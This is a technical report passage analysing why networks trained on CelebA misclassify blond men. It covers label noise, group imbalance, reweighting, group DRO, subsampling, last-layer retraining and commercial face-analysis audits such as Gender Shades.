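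The network that was far better for blond men was also wrong in about a third of the "blond" labels it assigned, compared with at most 27% for ERM. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the network is used. Yang and colleagues worry most about medical diagnosis, where a model with excellent worst-group accuracy might raise many false alarms. Their finding is a correlation among existing models, not a mathematical law. Moving the threshold for "blond" trades one kind of error for the other, but a network that judged hair colour more accurately could reduce both.

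## How much of the gap is due to imbalance rather than faulty labels or harder images?

Faulty labels and difficult photographs cannot explain most of the gap by themselves. In the 2020 comparison by Sagawa and colleagues described earlier, making the groups equal in size cut a large network's worst-group error from more than 50% to at most 15.1%, even though the photographs and labels of the blond men stayed the same.

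Labels and difficulty could still account for much of that 15%. They could also make imbalance do more damage than it otherwise would.

### How reliable the "blond" label is

Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 random CelebA photographs for all forty attributes. The two agreed on at least 95% of the photographs for only 12 attributes. Blond hair was not one of them, with 101 disagreements, compared with 3 for eyeglasses, 23 for "Male", 284 for brown hair and 512 for high cheekbones. Agreement on high cheekbones was no better than random guessing would produce.

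These labels were new, so they show how hard the question is but not how consistent CelebA's own labels are. To test consistency, Wu and colleagues searched the dataset for copies of the same picture. They used face-recognition software to find candidates and checked them by eye, which left 5,068 pairs. CelebA's labels for blond hair differ in 112 of them.

That is only 2.2% of the pairs, but most pairs show people who are not blond. Of the 1,606 photographs labelled blond in these pairs, 112 (7.0%) have a copy labelled not blond. Some of these contradictions may be reasonable, since copies from different websites can differ in brightness, which changes how blond someone looks.

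Wu and colleagues also estimated error rates, but only for the 12 most consistent attributes. For several rare traits, positive labels were wrong far more often than negative ones. For baldness, 43.4% of positive labels and 0.4% of negative labels were wrong, and for grey hair, 17.0% and 3.8%. When few people have a trait, a large part of the group labeled as having it can be errors even if only a small share of everyone else is mislabeled.

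The same arithmetic applies to blond men. Suppose that the labellers wrongly called a small share of non-blond people blond, and did so equally often for women and men:

| Share of non-blond people wrongly labelled blond | Wrong labels among the 22,880 blond women | Wrong labels among the 1,387 blond men |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 72 (0.3%) | 67 (5%) |
| 0.5% | 358 (1.6%) | 334 (24%) |
| 1% | 716 (3.1%) | 669 (48%) |

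The numbers of wrong labels are nearly equal in each row, but they make up very different shares of their groups. In the largest group, the 71,629 non-blond women, 139 wrong labels would be 0.2% of the photographs and would hardly affect what a network learns. Among blond men, the same number would be 10%.

Wrongly labelling blond people "not blond" matters too. Puli and colleagues examined the mistakes of a network they had trained on equal-sized groups, and found that many of the people it had supposedly misclassified were blond but labelled "not blond". At least one was a man. If 1% of the men labelled "not blond" were really blond, the training set would contain 669 mislabelled blond men, compared with 1,387 men labelled blond. Puli and colleagues show 56 of the mistakes but do not estimate how common such labels are. Mislabelled photographs are overrepresented among any good network's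 mistakes, so looking only at mistakes makes the problem seem more common than it is.

### How much wrong labels could explain

Let $e$ be the share of the 180 "blond men" in the test set whose hair is not blond. A standard network will call nearly all of them "not blond", and each of those answers counts as an error. If the network's accuracy on the men who really are blond is $p$, then

$$\text{measured accuracy}\approx(1-e)\,p.$$

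If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, a network that always judges hair color correctly can score at most $1-e$. With 10% wrong labels, the maximum is 90%, and the 41.1% measured in 2019 would correspond to a true accuracy of about 46%. For wrong labels to explain the whole failure, 106 of the 180 labels would have to be wrong.

The labels are very unlikely to be that bad. Puli and colleagues trained a network on equal-sized groups, using one of their own loss functions rather than ERM, and it reached at least 89% accuracy on every group, measured against the original test labels. If that network classified hair by its appearance, at most about 11% of the blond men in the test set have wrong labels. Correcting them would raise the 2019 figure by no more than about 5 percentage points.

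This reasoning works for random errors but not for systematic ones, which a network can learn. Wu and colleagues showed this with CelebA's label for a slightly open mouth. They estimated that 20.9% of the "closed" labels and 1.6% of the "open" labels were wrong, or about 12% overall. A network that classified every mouth correctly would therefore have matched about 88% of the labels. Four networks trained on those labels matched 94% of them, but only 85% or 86% of the corrected labels. The networks had evidently learned to reproduce some of the labellers' mistakes.

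Labellers may also have applied their own standards to blond hair, such as a stricter one for men. An accuracy of 89% would then mean that the network had learned those standards. It would still show that the labels of blond men are consistent enough for a network to predict.

The "Male" label can also be wrong, and these errors would tend to make the gap look smaller, because a blond woman wrongly labelled "Male" counts as a blond man but a network will usually get her hair right. Wu and colleagues found that 4.2% of the "Male" labels in their sample were wrong. If that rate held for the whole training set, and a quarter of the women affected were blond, mislabelled women would make up about half of the 1,387 "blond men". The duplicates suggest a much smaller problem, since their "Male" labels disagree in only 12 pairs. An error rate based on those pairs would put about 45 women in the group.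 That estimate would miss any woman mislabelled in both copies, so the true number may lie between the two.

### Are photographs of blond men harder to classify?

The photographs of blond men are not unusually hard to classify in general. Networks classify about nine in ten of them correctly when the task is to predict "Male" instead of hair colour. Heavy blur or bad lighting would presumably have lowered accuracy on that task too.

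Hair colour could still be harder to judge in men, because short hair covers fewer pixels and leaves less to see in a badly lit picture. A researcher could check this by comparing blond men with blond women who have similar hair, but CelebA's attributes are not enough to match them reliably. They don't include hair length or lighting. They do include straight and wavy hair, but the two people who relabelled the 1,000 photographs disagreed about straight hair in 369 of them and about wavy hair in 299.

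"Gender" may stand for several cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that a network has to infer it from simpler features, including beards, hairstyle, chin shape and makeup. A network that seems to use gender might mostly be using hair length. It would then also fail on blond women with short hair, but accuracy by group would not reveal this, because those women are averaged in with all other blond women. Short blond hair is also rare in the training set, so some of the apparent difficulty may be another form of imbalance.

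Groups can also differ in how varied their images are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, analyse this for a network with one hidden layer. Their data are a mixture of groups,

$$x\sim\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda_l\,\mathcal N(\mu_l,\Sigma_l),$$

where group $l$ makes up a share $\lambda_l$ of the data, has its average at $\mu_l$, and spreads around that average as described by $\Sigma_l$. One rule determines the labels in every group. They prove an upper bound on each group's error and then change one property at a time. The bound gets worse if the group's average moves away from zero, and also if its spread becomes either very small or very large. A larger share improves the bound for the group with the smallest spread but worsens it for the group with the largest.

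So a larger share does not always have to help a minority. However, the theory is a poor guide to blond men. Equal shares help them a great deal in practice, even though LaBonte and colleagues found that their features tend to be more spread out than those of blond women, which might suggest that a larger share would hurt them. The likely reason is that the theory describes groups that differ in their images and does not include a shortcut, meaning an attribute that predicts the label. It also concerns upper limits on error, and the error itself need not change in the same way.

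### Experiments that change the proportions

The most direct test is to change how strongly the label and the attribute are associated and leave everything else alone. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, did this with CelebA by choosing subsets in which hair colour and gender were more or less closely linked, while keeping the total number of photographs constant. They measured the result with a statistic that compares two models on the worst group in the test set:

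$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{RW})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{ERM})}.$$

$X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ are that group's images and labels. $M_{ERM}$ is an ERM network, and $M_{RW}$ is the same network trained with the reweighted loss described earlier, which discourages it from using the attribute. $K$ is large when the reweighted network gives the correct labels a much higher probability than the ERM network does, and it is near zero when reweighting makes no difference.

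Both networks are tested on the same photographs with the same labels, so faulty labels or hard images that increase both networks' errors equally do not raise $K$.

$K$ rose as the link between hair colour and gender became stronger. For ordinary CelebA it was 2.39, the highest of the 11 datasets in the main comparison. A set of chest X-rays was second at 1.35, followed by Waterbirds at 1.32. If $K$ is an average over photographs and uses natural logarithms, 2.39 means that the reweighted network typically gave the correct label about eleven times the probability that the network trained without reweighting did.

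A weakness of the test is that, in a subset of fixed size, a stronger association generally also means fewer blond men. The rise in $K$ therefore combines the effect of the association with the effect of having fewer blond men to learn from.

Two other experiments by Bell and colleagues show that unequal group sizes are not enough to cause a large failure. They built a dataset of animals and plants photographed in Asia or Europe, with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. A simple classifier could not identify the continent from the pictures, so a network had no usable shortcut, and $K$ was only 0.22. When they instead put the birds from Waterbirds on urban and rural backgrounds, which are easy to tell apart, $K$ stayed at 1.32. Animals and plants may also be easier to distinguish than two kinds of bird, which could explain part of the low $K$ in the first experiment.

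They also made Waterbirds harder by adding noise. Noise in the birds raised $K$, and noise in the backgrounds lowered it as long as birds and backgrounds were correlated. Difficulty and imbalance therefore interact. When it is harder to see what determines the label, a network gains more from the shortcut and does worse on the minority.

Bell and colleagues used $K$ to assess which datasets are valid tests of methods against spurious correlations. A valid dataset had to show a difference in ERM's accuracy between groups, separate good methods from bad ones, and rank methods much as datasets with a similar $K$ do. CelebA did reasonably well on all three criteria, which supports the view that its gap is largely due to spurious correlation. They still argue against using it as a benchmark, because its binary gender label reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

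### Fewer men or women, or a stronger association?

Making one gender rare turns out to matter much less than the association does, at least for the label "Attractive". Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, trained an ERM network to predict that label from CelebA photographs reduced to 48 by 48 pixels. They then resampled the training set so that one gender made up only 5% of it:

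| ERM network | Original proportions | One gender cut to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in true positive rate between women and men | 36.8 ± 1.5 points | 42.4 ± 1.8 points |
| That difference plus the difference in false positive rate | 75.0 ± 2.1 points | 79.3 ± 1.6 points |
| Average precision (how well the network ranks people with the label above those without it) | 84.5 ± 0.4% | 84.1 ± 0.3% |

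The drastic cut added only 5.6 points to the difference in true positive rate. Most of the difference already existed when men made up about 42% of the photographs. The two genders were fairly balanced then, but the share of people labelled "Attractive" differed between them by 40 points. Removing photographs of one gender at random would leave this association between gender and the label in place.

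The result may not hold for blond hair. Slightly more than half of the photographs are labeled "Attractive", so positive examples are not scarce, as they are for blond hair. Training was also very short, at 150 steps of 128 images, or fewer than 20,000 photographs.

In a second experiment, Shkabrii and colleagues varied only the association between gender and the label "Smiling". They kept the number of photographs, the share of people smiling and the share of each gender fixed. As the difference between the genders' actual smiling rates grew from 5 to 45 points, the difference between the rates predicted by the ERM network grew from 4.0 to 45.7 points. A perfect classifier would have gone from 5 to 45, so the network exaggerated even the strongest association by less than a point.

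For "Attractive", the predicted difference was 52.8 points, almost 13 more than the true difference of 40. The smiling and attractiveness tasks used different networks, so they are not strictly comparable, but the contrast fits the noise experiments on Waterbirds. A smile is fairly easy to see, and the network ranked smiling people above others with an average precision of about 98%. The two people who relabelled photographs for Wu and colleagues disagreed about smiling in 141 of 1,000 cases, about attractiveness in 377 and about blond hair in 101. Blond hair therefore seems closer to smiling on this measure, but the 48-to-1 odds against a man being blond are far more lopsided than anything in the smiling experiment.

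Using an artificial attribute can almost completely rule out differences in label quality and image difficulty. The April 2026 *Reproducibility study* adds a watermark to CelebA photographs and links its opacity to smiling. In one version, each of the two majority groups makes up 49% of the data and each minority group 1%. Since the watermark isn't a facial feature, the minority photographs should be no harder and no worse labelled than the rest.

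The study also has a hair-colour task with real gender labels. One version is 25% non-blond women, 25% non-blond men, 49% blond women and 1% blond men, which keeps the lopsided association of the full dataset but removes the shortage of blond people. Both tasks have only 800 training photographs, with 8 in each minority group, so they combine a strong association with extreme scarcity. They suit the study's purpose of comparing correction methods, but they cannot show how much each factor contributes when there are 1,387 blond men.

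### What share of the gap is left for imbalance

The network of Puli and colleagues reached 89% with equal groups, so it misclassified at most about 20 of the 180 blond men in the test set. The 2019 ERM network misclassified 106. By this rough estimate, at least 86 of its errors, or about 81%, were on photographs that the network of Puli and colleagues classified correctly.

Balancing removes a smaller share of the worst group's errors when the ERM network is better, because there are fewer errors to remove. The share is about 60% for the tuned network of Puli and colleagues, which has 72.8% worst-group accuracy, and 46% for the best result of Idrissi and colleagues, at 79.7%. Both figures are based on the assumption that blond men are the worst group each time, and they include any benefit from the different loss function. The comparison by Sagawa and colleagues at the start of this section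 used the same type of network throughout, and balancing the groups removed at least 70% of the worst group's errors.

The remaining errors, on 11% to 15% of the worst group, could come from wrong labels, hard photographs or scarcity, and none of these experiments separates the three. Scarcity is still a possible cause because equalizing the groups removes the association and the shortage of blond people but adds no blond men to the training set. In the dataset, 7% of blond labels conflict with the label on a duplicate, which suggests that wrong labels could cause a good part of the errors.

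The errors that disappear when the groups are balanced result from imbalance and ambiguous photographs together. In the earlier example, a man's hair gives ten-to-one evidence that he is blond. Under CelebA's proportions, the probability that he is blond is only 17%, so a classifier that picks the more likely label gets him wrong if he is blond. With equal groups, the probability is 91%. A man whose hair was more clearly blond would have been classified correctly under either set of proportions.

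## Does balancing the data close the gap?

Balancing the data closes most of the gap on CelebA. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with ERM and a very strong penalty on its weights. It had 95.8% average accuracy and 37.8% accuracy on the worst group, a gap of 58 points. The same type of network trained with group DRO reached 93.5% and 86.7%, a gap of about 7 points. Worst-group accuracy rose by about 49 points, and average accuracy fell by about 2.

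The remedies correct different problems, so comparing them also tests the explanations for the failure. Some remove only the shortage of blond people, while others also remove the association between hair colour and gender, but none adds new photographs of blond men.

### How the methods work

Class balancing makes blond and non-blond people count equally, and needs no gender labels in training. Class subsampling keeps all 24,267 photographs of blond people and a random 24,267 of the other 138,503. Class reweighting keeps every photograph but draws blond people more often, so they make up half of an average training batch. Either way, blond men are still only 2.9% of the examples the network trains on.

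Group subsampling keeps all 1,387 images of blond men and a random 1,387 images from each of the other three groups. That leaves 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the training set. It discards 94% of the images of blond women and 98% of the images of non-blond people.

Group reweighting keeps all the photographs and uses the reweighted loss described earlier, which amounts to minimising the plain average of the four group losses $L_g$:

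$$\hat\theta_{\text{RW}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac14\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}L_g(\theta).$$

Idrissi and colleagues balance the data by drawing from the four groups equally often. In an epoch of 162,770 draws, each blond man appears about 29 times and each non-blond woman about 0.6 times.

Group DRO replaces the equal weights with the least favourable ones:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g\in\mathcal G}q_g\,L_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_{g}q_g=1.$$

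This is the worst-group objective from the start of the report, written with explicit weights. In practice, group DRO adjusts the weights during training, giving more to groups with high losses. Under equal weights, a group that is harder to classify can keep a higher loss than the others, but group DRO gives it extra weight until its loss falls to their level.

The odds argument used earlier predicts how much each kind of balance should help. For the same example of hair that gives ten-to-one evidence of being blond, the results are:

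| Training data | Odds against a man being blond | Odds against a woman being blond | Probability of blond for this man | Probability of blond for this woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 | 17% | 76% |
| Class-balanced | 8.4 to 1 | 0.55 to 1 | 54% | 95% |
| Group-balanced | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 91% | 91% |

Class balancing is enough to get this particular man classified correctly, but only just. It multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so the odds of being blond remain about 15 times as high for a woman as for a man with the same hair. Group balancing removes that difference. (Balancing gender alone does neither, as explained earlier.)

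### What a carefully tuned comparison found

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods in 2022, giving each the same wide search over settings as ERM. These are their worst-group accuracies on CelebA:

| Method | Gender labels in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 ± 3.7% |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 ± 3.3% |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 ± 2.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8% |
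| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 ± 1.1% |

The results fall in the order the odds argument predicts, but the differences are small. Group DRO beats ERM by 7.2 points, or 13 of the 180 blond men in the test set.

The ± values are standard deviations over five runs. The standard error of the difference between group DRO and ERM is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{3.7^2}{5}+\frac{1.1^2}{5}}\approx 1.7\text{ points},$$

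and the difference is about four times that. By the same calculation, group subsampling is 3.0 standard errors ahead of ERM and group reweighting 2.5, which is borderline with so few runs. Class reweighting is only 1.7 ahead, and class subsampling is level with ERM.

The error bars therefore support the claim that group DRO and group subsampling beat even a well-tuned ERM network, but they don't show that class balancing helps or which group method is best. In their own significance test, Idrissi and colleagues found no difference on CelebA among the three methods that use gender labels in training, or among those that don't.

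As explained earlier, their ERM baseline owes much of its strength to model selection with gender labels. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, balancing mattered more. The figures below are averages over CelebA and their three other datasets:

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% |
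| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |

Group subsampling's lead over ERM doubles from about 5 points to about 10, though this comparison is somewhat artificial because few people would have gender labels for the training set and none for the validation set. Class reweighting needs no gender labels, and its lead also roughly doubles. Careful tuning and balancing partly substitute for each other, so the 7-point gain on CelebA understates what balancing does for an ordinary, lightly tuned network.

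### When weighting has no effect

A network that fits every training image has almost no loss left in any group, as explained earlier, so neither reweighting nor group DRO has much to act on. The 2019 results of Sagawa and colleagues show what changes when the network is constrained:

| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
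| Usual penalty, all 50 epochs | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Penalty 1,000 times as strong | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Usual penalty, 1 epoch | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Group DRO needs a strong penalty or early stopping to do better than ERM, and ERM with either of them is even worse on the blond men. This fits the earlier diagnosis, because group DRO stops training from neglecting the blond men, and the penalty or early stopping limits memorisation.

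The constraint can also come from a low learning rate and early stopping instead of a strong penalty. Idrissi and colleagues trained their best group DRO network with the usual weak penalty but a very low learning rate, and stopped after about 15 epochs.

Sagawa and colleagues also proposed a variant of group DRO that adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. This term is their rough estimate of the gap between training and test loss. It is largest for blond men, the smallest group, so training has to push their loss lower than that of the other groups.

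A linear model trained for a long time tends towards the max-margin solution described earlier, which requires a margin of at least 1 on every training example. Multiplying an example's loss by 50 doesn't change that requirement, but deleting the example removes it, so discarding data can change the solution even without any penalty.

This has been proven only for linear models, but Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. When they considered only networks with a weak penalty and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling.

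The memorisation account leads to the same expectation. In the full training set, a network that classifies every man as "not blond" has to memorise 1,387 exceptions among 68,261 men. In the subsample, there are still 1,387 exceptions but only 2,774 men, so the rule is wrong half the time and the network has to use the hair instead.

### Why throwing data away can move the boundary

It is still odd that a network should do better with 3.4% of the data. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give an explanation based on the most extreme examples in each group. Their simplest case has a single feature and two classes. The max-margin boundary then lies halfway between the two classes' closest points:

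$$t=\tfrac12\left(\max_{i:\,y_i=-1}x_i+\min_{i:\,y_i=+1}x_i\right).$$

Only two examples determine $t$, and both are outliers. A larger class usually has more extreme outliers, so it pushes the boundary towards the smaller class.

In a hypothetical example, a network reduces each photograph of a man to one score. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −4 for non-blond men and +4 for blond men, so the fairest boundary is 0. With CelebA's 66,874 non-blond men and 1,387 blond men, the highest non-blond score is typically about 0.2 and the lowest blond score about 0.8. The boundary ends up midway between these scores, near 0.5, which is on the blond men's side. If we keep only 1,387 non-blond men, their highest score is typically about −0.8, and the boundary returns to 0.

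The effect depends on the tails of the distribution. A bell curve has no end, so adding examples keeps producing more extreme scores. If the scores were spread evenly over a fixed interval, the highest of 66,874 and the highest of 1,387 would both be almost exactly at its upper end. The boundary would hardly move, and discarding data would bring no benefit. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove both kinds of result for broad families of distributions.

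The argument extends to groups with one core and one spurious feature, where the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. If the tails spread out enough, the max-margin classifier converges to the one it would learn if the minority groups were missing. Subsampling then gives a lower worst-group error with high probability. For distributions without tails, the classifier converges to one that ignores the spurious feature, even with unequal groups.

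The theory correctly predicts the direction of the failure on CelebA but can't explain its size. In the invented example, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.5 raises the error rate on blond men from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 4,500, whereas real networks misclassify more than half of them. The theorem for groups also requires the outliers of the larger groups to reach further than those of the smaller groups by at least the distance that the attribute puts between the group averages. With normal distributions and CelebA's group sizes, they reach only about one standard deviation further, and a network's features usually separate women from men by much more than that.

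Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested subsampling on CelebA. They trained a network by ERM, then retrained only its final layer on equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 36% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. When they repeated this after compressing each photograph's 2,048 features to four numbers, worst-group accuracy rose from 40% to 83%. The features they plotted had tails, and they conclude that the mechanism might contribute to the success of subsampling.

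### The collapse late in training

Repeatedly drawing the same few photographs has its own drawback. Idrissi and colleagues' best group-reweighted CelebA network stopped training after 6.2 epochs on average. By then it would have been trained on each photograph of a blond man about 180 times, assuming 162,770 draws per epoch.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that early stopping makes reweighting resemble subsampling, because the network has seen only 44% of the majority examples by that point. But their formula gives about 44% after one epoch and about 97% after 6.2 epochs. Early stopping more likely helps by limiting how often the network sees the blond men.

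If training continues, the late collapse mentioned earlier can erase the gains. Zhang's 2025 thesis reports this for both upsampling (drawing rare examples more often) and upweighting (multiplying their loss). LaBonte and colleagues found in 2024 that class balancing could end up no better than no balancing. Hill and colleagues saw the same collapse in 2025 when they balanced all four groups, so equalising the groups does not protect against it if the method relies on repeating examples. Average accuracy gives little warning because it varied only modestly between the methods.

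Subsampling avoids the collapse, and in LaBonte and colleagues' 2024 experiments, class subsampling was the best form of class balancing on CelebA, at 74.1%. Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling, which did no better than ERM in their comparison. The two findings are compatible because Idrissi and colleagues used gender labels to stop each network at its best point, which keeps reweighting from collapsing, while LaBonte and colleagues trained every network to the end.

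Whether class subsampling helps depends on which class the small group belongs to. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the method does badly because it can discard the few examples of the worst group. In CelebA it keeps every blond person, so it loses no blond men. In Waterbirds it discards examples from the larger class, landbirds, which contains a small group photographed over water. LaBonte and colleagues found that class subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy on that dataset.

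LaBonte and colleagues also tried discarding part of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one to match. On CelebA, this made the collapse much milder but did not beat plain class subsampling.

### Retraining only the last layer

The cheapest remedy leaves most of the network alone. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, describe the standard version, called deep feature reweighting:

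1. Train the whole network by ERM on the full training set.
2. Take half of the validation set, keep everyone in its smallest group, and discard people from the other groups until all four are the same size.
3. Run these photographs through the network once and store their features.
4. Fit a new final layer to the stored features, with a penalty on its weights.
5. Repeat with ten random selections and average the results, using the other half of the validation set to choose the penalty.

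For CelebA, the second step leaves about 91 photographs per group, or roughly 360 in all. The final layer has about 4,000 weights, so fitting it takes very little computation.

The method can work because the features of an ERM network already contain enough information about hair colour. Hill and colleagues found that this holds even after a collapse. Training with class upweighting left their CelebA network with very low worst-group accuracy, but retraining the final layer on class-balanced data raised this to about the level of the best class-balanced network.

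The 2023 paper lists these worst-group accuracies on CelebA, some of them taken from earlier work:

| Method | Gender labels used for fitting | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | None | 67.2 ± 5.6% |
| Class-balanced last layer | None | 73.7 ± 2.8% |
| Last layer fine-tuned on disagreements | None | 83.9 ± 0.9% |
| Group-balanced last layer, 2023 version | Half of the validation set | 87.0 ± 1.1% |
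| Group-balanced last layer, original version | Half of the validation set | 89.4 ± 0.9% |
| Group DRO with early stopping | The whole training set | 90.6 ± 1.6% |

The group-balanced last layer comes within a few points of group DRO, although group DRO uses gender labels for all 162,770 training images. The difference between class and group balance is also much larger here than in the tuned comparison. Using equal numbers of blond and non-blond people raises the last layer only to about 74%, while using equal groups raises it to between 87% and 89%. This is good evidence that the association between hair colour and gender causes much of the gap, beyond what the shortage of blond people causes.

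Hill and colleagues found that on CelebA, retraining the last layer on a group-balanced subsample also worked consistently better than retraining it with upsampling or upweighting, regardless of how they had trained the rest of the network.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues built on this method in 2026. They also freeze the features of an ERM network, but don't use group labels. Their method finds the validation photographs with the highest losses in each class. It then alters the stored features of a class-balanced set of training images, step by step, so that a final layer trained on them does better on those hard cases. This takes a few minutes on a single graphics processor. Their CelebA experiments use the altered versions of the dataset described earlier, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table.

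Hill and colleagues doubt that last-layer retraining with estimated group labels can improve much further. Their experiments suggest that last-layer retraining helps mainly by improving the balance between groups. If so, retraining with estimated labels can probably do no better than retraining with the true ones.

### What balancing costs

The first drawback of balancing the data is that it requires gender labels. CelebA includes them, but most collections of photographs do not, and adding them can be expensive and raises privacy concerns. The fine-tuning method in the table above trains without gender labels. It compares the finished ERM network with a copy saved early in training, then retrains the final layer on photographs that the two classify differently. These photographs contain a larger share of the minority group, and as few as 20 of them need hair-colour labels. The method still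 requires a small validation set with gender labels for choosing its settings.

An older method, Just Train Twice, works similarly on the whole network. It trains briefly, repeats the misclassified images many times, and trains again. Idrissi and colleagues measured 75.6 ± 7.7% for it on CelebA, no better than their ERM baseline.

The second drawback is that average accuracy fell by 2.3 to 4 points in the experiments described above. With the strong penalty, group DRO made about 460 more errors in total than ERM on the 19,962 test photographs. It classified at least 88 more blond men correctly, so it must have made about 550 more errors on everyone else. Most of these were presumably non-blond people whom the network labelled blond, which is the loss of precision discussed earlier.

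Some of that loss is unavoidable, because "not blond" is the better guess in this dataset for a man whose hair color is unclear. Balancing gives up that advantage to treat women and men with the same hair color alike.

In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, group subsampling cut the median computing time per epoch to 5 minutes, from 39 minutes with either ERM or group DRO.

Even at 90.6%, the best of these results, a network misclassifies about one in eleven photographs in its worst group. Wrong labels, hard-to-classify photographs and the small number of blond men could all contribute to these errors. More photographs of blond men would help to separate these causes, but every group-balanced training set drawn from CelebA is limited to the same 1,387.

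## What does the CelebA result say about harm from face-attribute systems?

Misjudging a blond man's hair colour harms almost no one. Researchers study the task as a stand-in for cases in which the rare group is already disadvantaged and the prediction matters. The comparison holds for another system only if, as in CelebA, the label is much rarer in one group than in another in the training data, the photographs contain a cue to group membership that a network can use as a shortcut, and somebody makes a decision that depends on the output.

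Even then, low accuracy does not show who is harmed. Suppose police search video footage for a blond man with software like the 2019 network, which missed 106 of 180 blond men. The error may help him if he is a suspect, but it may lead to his death if he is a missing person.

### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known evidence from commercial systems is an audit of gender classifiers. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist sorted the portraits by skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as darker skin. They found these error rates:

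| | Share of portraits | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

IBM's overall error rate was 12.1%. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, is 59.4% lighter-skinned men and 4.4% darker-skinned women. On a test set with that make-up, IBM's error rates for each group would average only about 5%. The average error on a skewed test set can hide a large failure on a small group, as with blond men in CelebA.

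Differences in photo quality do not fully explain the results. The South African portraits were fairly uniform and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. On these, Microsoft's service made no errors on men or on lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

### Too few people, or a skewed combination?

Darker-skinned women can be rare in a dataset even when skin type and gender are unrelated. In IJB-A, 24.6% of people are women and 20.4% have darker skin. If the two were independent, darker-skinned women would make up 5.0% of the dataset, close to the actual 4.4%. In CelebA, by contrast, blond men are only about a seventh as common as they would be if hair color and gender were independent.

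Skin colour and gender are even less associated in Adience, a benchmark for gender classification. Women make up 54% of its darker-skinned people and 52% of its lighter-skinned people, so a network trained on such data would gain almost nothing by using skin colour to guess gender. It might still do badly on darker-skinned women because the training data included too few of them.

Discarding photographs of other people helps in CelebA because it removes a misleading association. If the only problem is that a group is scarce, discarding other photographs does not help, and developers need to collect more photographs of that group.

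The companies did not say what data they had used to train the commercial classifiers, and it can't be inferred from IJB-A and Adience. The errors Face++ made do resemble those of a classifier that uses a shortcut. It misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women but hardly any darker-skinned men, whereas a classifier that was just less accurate on darker faces would probably have made many errors on both. But Face++ could also have relied on hairstyles or face shapes that were less common among the women in its training data, a possibility that Buolamwini and Gebru raise for all three services. Their audit is strong evidence of a disparity in 2017, but it cannot show that the cause was the same as in CelebA.

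### What later audits found

All three companies quickly reduced the disparities in new versions of their systems. When auditors repeated the test in August 2018, the gap between the best- and worst-classified groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's service, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women.

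In their announcements, IBM and Microsoft stressed the role of training data, but they did not publish enough detail for outsiders to tell what caused the improvement. IBM also reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the auditors' 17.0%, because it counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence.

Of the related tasks tested more recently, age estimation is the closest to attribute prediction, and decisions often depend on it, such as whether to let someone use a website. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested prototype algorithms and reported in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) that accuracy depends on image quality, gender, region of birth, age and interactions among these factors. An algorithm can therefore do well on women overall and on older people overall, and still do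 badly on older women.

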